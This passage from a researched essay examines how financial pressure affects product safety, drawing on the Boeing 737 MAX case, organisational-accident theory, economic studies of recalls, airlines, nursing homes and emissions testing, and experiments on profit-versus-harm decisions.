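Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal. In 2025 the department dropped its demand for a plea, and Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists a second fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for safety and compliance. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, leaving it with no further punishment. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 because he believed the law required him to, but he wrote that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe.

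Boeing has no conviction over the crashes, and an appeals court refused to revive the case in March 2026. Boeing's lawyer had told the judges that more than 60 families supported the deal (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). In May, the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Payments from the new fund were due to begin in late August.

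### Accidents as a product of organisations

Many people who study disasters would focus more on how the organisation worked than on finding a guilty executive. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out one version of this view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems are prone to disaster because their parts interact in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot see, and because each failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. In such a system, small faults will eventually combine, even if everyone is competent and careful. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions.

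MCAS fits part of this description. Boeing added it to make the plane handle safely, and in both crashes the software worked as programmed. But Perrow's argument is strongest for combinations of faults that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and a Boeing employee had asked about this combination in 2015. A version of MCAS on a Boeing military tanker already compared two sensors, and Boeing later changed the MAX version to do the same.

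Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how people can come to accept a known danger. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and cleared the next launch. They then took the successful flights as evidence that the damage was tolerable. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, rather than knowingly breaking them as she had expected, while their idea of an acceptable risk gradually shifted. GM's engineers repeated this *normalization of deviance* when they classified stalling as a customer convenience issue.

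The clearest example at Boeing is a warning light meant to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing learned that the light did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. The company planned to fix it in 2020, told neither the FAA nor the airlines, and delivered about 200 planes with the fault before the Lion Air crash. The concept fits the 2013 plan less well, because MCAS had no record of harmless failures in service that people could have gotten used to, and the employees wrote down why they wanted to downplay it.

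*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) treats incentives as one of six recurring causes of disaster and uses the MAX as its example. The other five are poor perception of risk, constant rush, a culture that suppresses bad news, the belief that safe parts make a safe system, and shifting responsibility to operators and users. The paper describes the same conditions at AI companies, for instance when developers treat a good test score as proof that a product is safe, or when safety reviewers cannot stop a launch. In its view, better models alone will not fix this, and neither will a "safety culture" that managers try to install like software. Critics inside a company need protection and enough authority to change a decision.

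Their evidence comes mainly from disasters, which raises the problem of *selection on the outcome*. They also write that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in information technology, so their list is more useful for deciding what to fix than for predicting who will fail.

### Drift or commercial pressure?

A sceptic can answer that drift is simply how commercial pressure appears to the people under it. Managers rarely order staff to trade safety for money, but they tell staff that the schedule matters, and staff learn which concerns are welcome. MAX managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing gave Teal stock options after the first flight as thanks for keeping to the schedule. Perrow later objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture understated the power of the managers who wanted to launch Challenger.

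Nearly all the errors that the House committee documented saved Boeing money or protected its training goal. This suggests that confusion alone does not explain them, because a merely confused organisation should sometimes waste money on needless precautions. The evidence is limited, though, because needless precautions do not cause crashes and the committee had no reason to look for them. The 2013 minutes are better evidence because they record cost and training as the reason for how Boeing described MCAS.

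Commercial pressure only partly explains why Boeing took such a bad risk. The crashes and the grounding cost it more than $20 billion, according to The Citizen's *32 Kenyan families to receive $2.7 million each*. Risking that loss to save $243.6 million made financial sense only if the chance of such a disaster was below about 1.2%. Managers who regarded simulator training as unnecessary would have put the chance far lower. Commercial pressure made them want to believe that, and the organisational account explains why nobody with all the relevant information corrected them.

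Vaughan's case is also a reason not to blame profit alone. NASA is a public agency, and its managers worried about launch schedules and budgets instead of shareholders. Kroll and colleagues give another example, the Soviet Union's rush to build nuclear plants before Chernobyl.

### What an inquiry can show

The House committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and conducted about two dozen official interviews. It could examine the company and its regulator together, and it did not have to prove that anyone had broken the law, which was important because much of what it found was lawful. A court decides whether a defendant violated a duty, but the committee could show that the law imposed no duty to disclose the 10-second test. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more safety information to the FAA.

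Lawsuits often end before anyone reaches such questions. Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, and the families gave up claims for punitive damages, so juries decide only how much compensation to award. In August 2026 one family was preparing for the third such trial, according to Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*. A plea bargain can also limit the facts presented to a court. In 2024 the government and Boeing gave the judge a statement of 55 facts. The victims' families' *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024) called it a "limited recitation" and proposed additions.

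An inquiry lacks some of a trial's safeguards. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members dismissed it as "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Nobody cross-examined the committee's witnesses on Boeing's behalf.

The investigators also knew that two planes had crashed. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know an outcome exaggerate how predictable it was. An email questioning MCAS now looks like an ignored warning, but Boeing's files may hold many similar questions about parts that have never failed. Investigators would have to compare how staff handled both to learn whether they dismissed concerns more readily when the training goal was at stake.

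Hindsight can also distort how we judge the FAA's decision to let the MAX keep flying after the first crash. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. Because that risk was spread over thousands of aircraft and several decades, a crash in the few months before a software fix seemed unlikely, even though the total sounds like an overwhelming reason to ground the plane. The 2012 simulator result is harder to excuse this way, because the test pilot called it catastrophic six years before anyone died.

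## Statistical studies of financial pressure and of the price companies pay

The tobacco, car, drug and aircraft cases came to light because people died, so they cannot show whether companies under financial pressure are usually less safe. Economists have tested this with records from whole industries, including many firms that never had a disaster. They have also measured how much a company loses when its product proves dangerous, because a large enough loss would give companies a financial reason not to neglect safety.

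### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines are a good place to start because they can hardly hide an accident and their profits vary widely from year to year. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident would not distort the comparison. She also adjusted for flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, the harsh conditions in Alaska, and the general improvement in safety over time.

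An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. At 1980s accident rates, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. Most of these accidents killed nobody. The estimate was imprecise and fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

The link between low profits and accidents became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years. Differences in management between airlines cannot explain why the same airline has more accidents after a bad financial year. They could explain a link across airlines, even if profits had no effect on safety, because good managers might be better at both making money and preventing accidents.

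The effect seemed to come mainly from the smaller airlines in the sample, while profits made no clear difference to accidents at the largest. Rose suggests that the FAA may have watched the largest airlines more closely, or that they could borrow more easily in a bad year. She could not tell from her data which was right. The data also showed no rise in accident risk after the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978, although many people had expected competition to make flying more dangerous.

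Peter Madsen, a management researcher, found a more complicated pattern in a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. According to BYU, his university, each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. An airline just short of its goal can reach it with a small saving, but one far behind cannot. Madsen doubts that managers consciously decide to cut safety spending for this reason.

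Rose and Madsen agree that finances affect safety, but they disagree about airlines in serious financial trouble. Rose's results suggest that these airlines are the most dangerous. The two studies covered different periods and measured financial pressure differently, so both could be right about their own samples. A regulator who inspected only the airlines losing the most money would be relying heavily on Rose's results.

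### Debt, stock options and busy factories

Debt puts similar pressure on manufacturers, because a company has to pay its lenders before it can spend money on testing. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or closer to bankruptcy, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls.

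Badly run companies might both borrow too much and make faulty products, so a link between debt and recalls would not by itself show that debt caused the recalls. Kini and colleagues therefore studied two events that reduced cash flow across a whole industry for reasons outside any one company's control. The link remained in these tests, which makes bad management a less likely explanation.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because a company often chooses when to announce one. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* notes that makers of medical devices often delay a recall long after they learn of a defect. If companies short of money delay longer, counting recalls understates how many faulty products they sell. General Motors, for example, would have looked safe on this measure for most of the decade in which it did not recall cars with the faulty ignition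 switch.

How a company pays its chief executive may also affect how much risk it takes. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $50 and the share rises to $80, the executive gains $30. If the share falls to $20, the executive doesn't use the option, while a shareholder who paid $50 has lost $30. Boards grant options partly to encourage cautious executives to take more risks, but customers may bear some of those risks.

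Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) tested this at FDA-regulated companies, such as drug makers. Gilroy reports in *Throwing caution to the wind* (2015) that they followed 386 chief executives from 2004 to 2011 and compared the share of each executive's pay that came from stock options over two years with recalls in the following year. An increase in that share from 25% to 75% was associated with a 35% higher probability of a recall, according to a press report quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). If a company had a 10% chance of a recall, an increase of that size would raise it to 13.5%.

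The link between stock options and recalls was strongest for new executives and almost absent for founders who still ran their companies. Wowak and colleagues think founders may care more about protecting the company than about a large payout. But boards do not grant options at random. A board that wants fast growth may choose a bold executive, pay in options and approve a hurried product launch, and the recall might then have happened under any pay scheme. Options have also become a smaller part of executive pay since the early 2000s, so the effect may matter less now. Research has since turned to what happens after a defect comes to light. *Mixed Gambles in Product Recalls* (2025) examines how options influence the way companies present their recalls to the public.

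Strong sales can also create pressure. *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* found that cars built in plants running above 100% of capacity had more than eight additional recalls, which cost their makers $167 million. Plants that busy are usually making popular cars, and their workers may not have time to build each one properly.

### Private equity and deaths in nursing homes

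Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. Since 2000 they have bought many American nursing homes. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021), Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied what happened to patients in 1,674 homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals. Their data covered 4.2 million short-stay patients, who were usually recovering from hospital treatment and whose care was paid for by the government's Medicare programme.

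The study compared the change in death rates after a purchase with the change over the same years at other homes. Deaths during the stay or in the 90 days after it rose by only 2%. But the purchased homes were also admitting healthier patients after the purchase, which should have lowered deaths, so the comparison probably understated the harm.

To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to choose a nearby nursing home. They calculated how much closer each patient lived to a home owned by private equity than to any other home. Living five miles closer, in relative terms, made a patient 2.6 percentage points more likely to go to a private-equity home. Economists call this relative distance an *instrument* because it affected which home patients chose but had almost nothing to do with how ill they were. Comparing patients who lived relatively closer with those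 who lived further away is therefore a little like assigning them to homes by lottery.

With this method, going to a home owned by private equity raised the death rate by about 2 percentage points, or 11%. Applied to every short stay in these homes over 12 years, that increase comes to about 22,500 additional deaths.

| After a private equity purchase | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Deaths, simple comparison | 2% higher |
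| Deaths, using distance | 11% higher |
| Nursing assistants' hours per patient | 3% lower |
| Interest payments | More than 200% higher |
| Reported net income | No clear change |

Changes in staffing may explain how this happens. After a purchase, nursing assistants, who help patients walk, wash and use the toilet, had less time for each patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, whose work is more medical. Deaths rose proportionally more among healthier patients, which fits a loss of everyday care better than a loss of medical skill.

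Gupta and colleagues compared these homes with other for-profit homes, so their result concerns unusually strong pressure for profit rather than profit itself. The setting also matters, because the average nursing home gets 75% of its revenue from the government and patients often choose the nearest one, so a home that lowers its standards may lose little business. Private equity has improved products in some other industries.

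The distance method accounts for who goes to which home, but only partly for which homes private equity firms choose to buy. An earlier study of five chains in Ohio found little sign of worse care, though it did not measure deaths. Homes owned by private equity also did no worse than others during the COVID-19 pandemic. The 11% estimate is still the strongest evidence here that financial incentives can cause deaths, because it measures deaths directly and its design addresses the most obvious alternative explanation.

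### Competition among garages

Competition usually encourages companies to give customers what they want, which is a problem when customers want something dangerous to other people. New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars, carried out by licensed private garages. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Because the state fixed the price of a test, garages could not compete by charging less, but they could compete by passing cars that should have failed. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

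Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means that each new competitor led to a pass for about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

Garages might cluster where people drive cleaner cars, which would also raise pass rates, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. One common trick is to erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test. This is easier on models from 2000 or earlier, because the test allows two of their internal checks to be incomplete, but only one on newer models. Competition raised the pass rate of the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. It also did not increase leniency at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose.

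New garages responded to nearby rivals more strongly than established ones did. Most new garages failed within two years, so they had a strong reason to please every driver. The fixed price limits how far this finding applies, because garages that set their own prices could attract customers with discounts instead of fraud.

In both New York's garages and Boeing's arrangement with the FAA, the people checking compliance depended on those they were checking. Boeing's inspectors had only one possible employer, and the pressure on them came from inside the company. In New York, drivers could choose their inspector, and having more choice made the inspections worse.

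### What a recall costs shareholders

Financial pressure would matter less if companies could expect to lose more from an unsafe product than they saved by making it. To measure the loss, economists usually look at the stock market. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved on the day of bad news if they had simply followed the market, and treat the rest of the movement as investors' estimate of the damage. They then subtract the costs that come directly from the event:

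reputational penalty = fall in market value − (fines + damages + repair costs).

The *reputational penalty* is the loss a company suffers because customers and partners trust it less. The effect of a single recall on a company's share price can be too small to distinguish from daily movements. Suppose a carmaker worth $20 billion recalls a million cars and spends $50 on each, or $50 million in total. Its market value may easily move by 1%, or $200 million, on an ordinary day. Researchers couldn't detect the cost of that one recall, so they average the results of many.

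In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) studied recalls of drugs and cars. They found that shareholders lost far more than the cost of repairing or destroying the products. The economist Boyan Jovanovic later used their estimates to put the fall in a company's value at about 12 times the direct cost of a recall. At that rate, a recall that directly cost a carmaker $50 million would reduce the company's value by $600 million, and cutting corners on safety would rarely be profitable.

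Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls in a paper with the same main title, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. After correcting problems in the sample, they found little evidence that the carmakers' shareholders had suffered a significant loss. Their criticism did not cover the drug recalls. A longer study of American and Japanese carmakers by Brad Barber and Masako Darrough (1996) again found losses.

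Recalls vary widely in severity, which may explain part of the disagreement. Carmakers recall vehicles frequently, often for minor defects, such as a faulty wiper, that give investors little reason to react. Drug recalls are rarer and more alarming. An average over many minor recalls is therefore a poor guide to what a company should expect after a deadly one, and an estimate of 12 times the direct cost depends heavily on which events a researcher includes.

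A company can value its reputation highly and still do too little to protect its customers. In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic built a model in which buyers cannot check quality before they pay, and each recall lowers the price they will pay afterwards. Fitting it to recall data and share prices, he estimated that reputation accounts for 8.3% of a company's value. But reputation alone produced only 26% of the benefit that society could get if companies took the right amount of care. The exact percentage depends on the model and on the disputed share-price reactions, but the general reasoning does not. Jovanovic proposes taxing recalls and paying companies a steady subsidy between them.

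A fall in the share price also deters managers only if they expect it and would be harmed by it. An executive who leaves before a recall may escape that harm, and GM's senior leaders apparently did not know enough about the switch to expect the share price to fall.

### When the victims are not customers

Companies that break environmental laws seem to lose little beyond the legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied 478 violations by American companies from 1980 to 2000 and knew the fines in 148 of them, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova. The companies' shares fell when the press first reported the violations, but the loss was about as large as the legal penalties, so almost none of it could be attributed to damaged reputation.

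Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. They then applied the method to more recent violations. Share prices fell less than they had after the earlier violations, and the average reputational penalty was still too small to distinguish from zero. One of the three had worked on the original study, so this was not a fully independent check, but it did test the result on new data.

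The natural explanation is that pollution is mostly an externality, so the polluter loses no customers over it. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo tested this explanation more directly in a 2017 study of financial firms that British regulators had punished. They found that the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine and compensation when the misconduct harmed customers or investors, but that there was no reputational loss when it harmed other people. Their comparison is more convincing than one between car recalls and oil spills, because the firms worked in the same industry and answered to the same regulators.

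This affects how large a fine should be. Seattle University's *CEJS Fellowship Summary*, which describes Wehrly's research, gives the standard rule that the expected total penalty should equal the harm. If p is the chance of being caught, L the legal penalty, R the reputational penalty and H the harm, then

p × (L + R) = H.

Suppose a company does $50 million of harm and has an even chance of being caught. The total penalty should be $100 million. If angry customers would cost the company $80 million, a legal penalty of $20 million is enough. If the victims are strangers and the company loses no business, the legal penalty has to be the full $100 million. A regulator who sets fines based only on the harm will be far too lenient with companies whose victims cannot take their business elsewhere.

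### Damage to rivals

Recalls can also reduce consumers' trust in companies that did nothing wrong. In 2007 American regulators announced 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. Most of the recalled toys contained too much lead, and nearly all of those came from China. In *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman found that the kinds of toys recalled sold unusually badly that Christmas. They also found that sales of toys for infants and young children fell at manufacturers that had recalled nothing.

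Parents had no way to test a toy for lead, so they avoided the whole category. Yet when a manufacturer recalled one kind of toy, sales of its other kinds did not fall disproportionately. NERA, an economics consultancy, estimated that the effect on the stock-market value of Mattel, which announced several of the best-known recalls, was negligible.

Volkswagen's emissions scandal also hurt its German rivals. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that reduced emissions during official tests but let the cars pollute far more on the road. Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost about 100,000 American sales because of the scandal. These brands probably gained some of Volkswagen's former customers, but they lost more sales to distrust of German engineering.

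Volkswagen paid more than $30 billion in fines, repairs and compensation. The extra pollution harmed strangers, but the company also harmed its customers, who had paid for clean cars and owned ones that were hard to sell. Its case therefore does not contradict the evidence on ordinary polluters.

When distrust of one company spreads to its rivals, the company at fault bears only part of the lost sales it causes. Careful companies also gain less from being careful, because worried buyers do not distinguish them from the rest. But these companies have a reason to support inspections or common standards, since a competitor's scandal can reduce their own sales.

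### Is product liability worth its cost?

Lawsuits are supposed to impose the part of the penalty that customers do not. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell doubt that lawsuits are worth the expense for products sold in large numbers. The possible benefits are safer products, prices that reflect the risk, and compensation for victims, but they argue that something else already provides much of each benefit. Regulators and reputation encourage safety, and most injured people have some insurance that pays their medical bills.

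They argue that liability, besides creating legal expenses, can push prices too high. Courts award damages for pain and suffering, and manufacturers pass the cost on to buyers, who in effect pay for insurance that few choose to buy for themselves. Some people may then go without a useful product.

The studies that found no gain in safety were mostly about small private aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine. Lawsuits over all of these products had increased sharply. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability is easier to defend for products with few buyers, because regulators and the press give such products less attention.

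A later study of aircraft supports part of their case. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft that were more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6% when a plane passed that age limit. Pilots seem to have taken more care once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. But these planes had been built long before, so the study provides little evidence about whether the threat of lawsuits leads companies to design safer new ones.

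The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in "The Easy Case for Products Liability Law" (2010). They argued that Polinsky and Shavell had treated thin evidence of a benefit as good evidence of no benefit, and had trusted markets and regulators too much. They also think the law serves to let an injured person hold the company responsible, because that person may have been wronged even if an insurer has paid the hospital. Comparing accident rates leaves out this purpose.

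The airline research gives some support to their statistical complaint. Earlier studies found little connection between profits and accidents, but Rose thinks they may have missed one because they covered too few accidents. Studies of liability face the same difficulty, since serious accidents with any one product are rare and depend on many things besides liability. These studies can rule out a very large improvement in safety more easily than a modest one.

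Polinsky and Shavell also treat reputation as a substitute for lawsuits, although it often depends on them. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) argues that people who would leave matters to the market underestimate how much the law helps the market punish misconduct. Customers cannot react to a danger they have never heard of, and *discovery* is one of the main ways they learn of dangers. The same article criticises regulators for letting companies settle without admitting or denying the allegations, because the public then learns too little.

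The GM ignition switch case shows that a lawsuit can expose a safety problem even in a widely sold product with a federal safety regulator, because the changed part came to light only through the Melton family's suit. One case cannot show that product liability as a whole is worth its cost. Polinsky and Shavell, who did not propose abolishing liability for every product, replied to their critics that a system this expensive needs better evidence than that. Goldberg and Zipursky, who were among those critics, did not claim that every lawsuit makes products safer.

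## Experiments on decisions that set profit against harm

Accident and recall records show what companies did under financial pressure, but rarely how their staff weighed the money against the harm. Experimenters can give people that choice directly and change one condition at a time. Most have done so in a classroom or laboratory, where the sums are small and nobody's job is at risk. A few have changed the incentives of real businesses.

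### The Panalba board

In 1969 the FDA planned to ban Panalba, an antibiotic sold by the American drug company Upjohn, because its side effects were sometimes fatal. J. Scott Armstrong turned the case into a role-play in *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977). Nearly 2,000 people from ten countries took part, mostly management students, with some executives on training courses. Each group played Upjohn's board and had 45 minutes to decide what to do. They read that Panalba caused an estimated 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, that rival drugs worked as well at the same price, and that bad publicity was unlikely to hurt Upjohn's other products.

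The boards could recall the drug at once, fight the ban in court and through politicians, or choose something in between. Armstrong estimated that fighting the ban instead of recalling the drug would save shareholders $16 million and cost customers $33.8 million in deaths and illness.

Armstrong gave some boards no instructions about whom they served. He told a second group that the board had resolved to serve shareholders, and a third that it had resolved to consider everyone with a stake in the company, including customers and employees. A fourth group had representatives of customers, employees, suppliers and the local community in place of most of the company insiders. The third and fourth groups also saw the estimated losses to customers and employees.

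| Board | Fought the ban | Middle course | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated duty (57 groups) | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Duty to shareholders (41) | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Duty to everyone with a stake (57) | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Representatives of each interest (59) | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Telling boards to serve shareholders made almost no difference, which suggests that most participants already assumed this was a director's job. Yet 76% of the participants Armstrong asked beforehand had said that, as managers, they would look after every group. He also gave 71 people a questionnaire describing the decision to fight the ban; 97% called it irresponsible and only 2% said they would have made it.

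Boards that were given a wider duty that included customers, and were shown customers' losses, were much less likely to fight the ban, but most still did not recall the drug. The options between fighting the ban and recalling the drug included selling it as hard as possible until the ban took effect. Showing boards the losses did not help when they had no stated duty to customers. Armstrong writes that stating the duty without showing the losses did not work either, but gives no figures.

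Armstrong invented some details, including the estimated losses, to make the case extreme. He also gave the directors role cards that encouraged them to fight. On the president's card he mentioned a friendly judge and a helpful lobbyist, and nobody on the ordinary board spoke for patients. So the 79% figure is a poor estimate of what real boards would do. The drop to 23% is more informative, because those boards had the same role cards apart from the statement of duty.

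The real Upjohn got a judge to block the FDA for a time and used political pressure before it had to withdraw Panalba in the United States in 1970. Armstrong says this supports using role-playing to predict behaviour. But he based the exercise on that case and suggested both tactics to the president, so the match is weak confirmation.

### Money for a mouse

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) made the harm real by offering people money to let a mouse die. Their instructions told participants that "the life of a mouse is entrusted to your care" (quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men*, 2013). The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have died, and the experimenters looked after any that participants saved.

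When people decided alone, 46% accepted €10 to let a mouse die. Other participants were paired as seller and buyer and bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In this small market, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with many traders, the price for a mouse fell much further. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. This is plausible because a trader can share the blame with a partner and see other people making the same deal.

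But the people deciding alone had made one choice, while the traders had bargained over ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, tested the effects of trading and repetition separately. They offered 404 people in Zurich a choice between up to 20 Swiss francs and a 60-franc donation towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The table gives the share who were willing at least once to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

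| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

With the number of rounds held equal, the market made no significant difference, but repetition significantly increased the share of people counted as willing. Some of that increase occurs because a person who accepts once in ten rounds counts as willing. But when Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead of the lowest, the share for ten rounds was still 57% in both settings.

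Many participants in Zurich went back and forth between generous and selfish choices, with no steady increase in their willingness to take the money. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may have treated one generous choice as permission for a selfish one. This pattern differs from the gradual drift in *normalization of deviance*, so the experiment is not a close parallel to the GM engineers who kept classifying complaints about stalling as a matter of convenience.

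Bartling and colleagues do not claim that markets never harm morals. They also studied a different harm from the one in the original mouse experiment, so they cast doubt on its explanation without testing it on mice. Still, the comparison in the mouse experiment cannot prove that commerce corrupts people.

### Punishing companies for a cost-benefit analysis

In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi, the economist who argued that smokers overestimated their risk, studied the people who judge companies after a product has caused harm. He began with a 1999 case in which a Los Angeles jury ordered GM to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu severely burned its passengers. The jury chose that sum partly because GM had compared the risk of fires with the cost of changing the design. A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

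Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service an account of a car accident. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefit and decided the improvement was not worthwhile. The mock jurors awarded punitive damages more often in those versions. A company that put a higher value on a life, which would normally lead it to spend more on safety, faced larger awards, perhaps because jurors used the figure as a starting point.

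Suppose two carmakers leave out a part that costs $20 per car and would prevent $12 of harm per car. One compared the cost and the benefit in writing, and the other never considered the part. Under Hand's formula, neither is negligent. If real jurors behave like Viscusi's, the carmaker that made the comparison runs the greater risk of punishment. Its lawyers may then advise staff not to write such comparisons down, and without them the company will miss improvements that are worth their cost.

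The jurors had some justification, because punitive damages are meant for companies that knowingly disregard a danger, and a written analysis proves that the company knew of it. Jurors may also distrust a company's figures, as readers of the Ford memo had reason to. MacCoun wrote in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the finding should surprise nobody after the Pinto controversy.

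Viscusi's participants read a short account and answered a survey on their own. They heard no witnesses or opposing lawyers, and nobody had to pay what they awarded. In a real case, a judge can reduce the damages. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than the mock jurors did. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* disputed the case against juries that Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie had made in a related study.

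Discussion among jurors might not correct the problem. A 2002 book by Viscusi, Hastie and others, reviewed in Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, described about twenty mock-jury experiments and reported that awards became larger and less predictable when people deliberated. In 2008 the Supreme Court declined to rely on this research because Exxon, which was fighting a large punitive award over an oil spill, had paid for part of it. The experiments give companies a reason to worry about written analyses, but they cannot show how often real juries have punished companies for them.

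### Comparing the laboratory with the case histories

Almost everyone who judged the Panalba decision from outside condemned it, but most ordinary boards made the same decision. Dennis Gioia similarly voted against a Pinto recall that he would have favoured before he joined Ford. Groups in advanced management courses fought the ban in 73% of cases, not significantly less than the 81% among younger students, so inexperience does not explain the boards' choice.

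The comparison is limited because every Panalba director read an estimate of the deaths before voting, while key people at GM and Boeing apparently did not know how dangerous their designs were. A duty to customers would probably not have helped them unless someone had also collected the missing facts. Viscusi's results suggest that a company's lawyers might object to putting those facts in writing.

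Laboratory experiments also cannot show how people would act when the stakes are as high as in real business decisions. Someone who lets a mouse be killed for €10 might refuse to sell a dangerous car for a large bonus, or might sell it after years of loyalty to an employer. Participants spend about an hour on the task and face no rival, regulator or angry boss.

### Who pays the auditor?

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) avoided most of these problems by experimenting on real factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They worked with the state's pollution regulator, which could fine a factory or have its electricity cut off.

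Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories have needed a yearly *third-party audit*, an examination of a company's product or practices by an outside body. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

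But each factory chose and paid its auditor. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer, and one known for leniency could expect more work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the prices factories paid, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 they picked about half at random for a new two-year arrangement.

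| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the factory | At random |
| Payment | From the factory, at a negotiated price | From a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

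The colleges also measured pollution at some of the other factories, without warning the auditors, to check how honestly auditors usually reported. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of the factories just under the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the law.

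Under the new arrangement, false readings of this kind fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new arrangement. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

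The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. They risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power. For pollution less than 50% over the limit, the share was below 10%.

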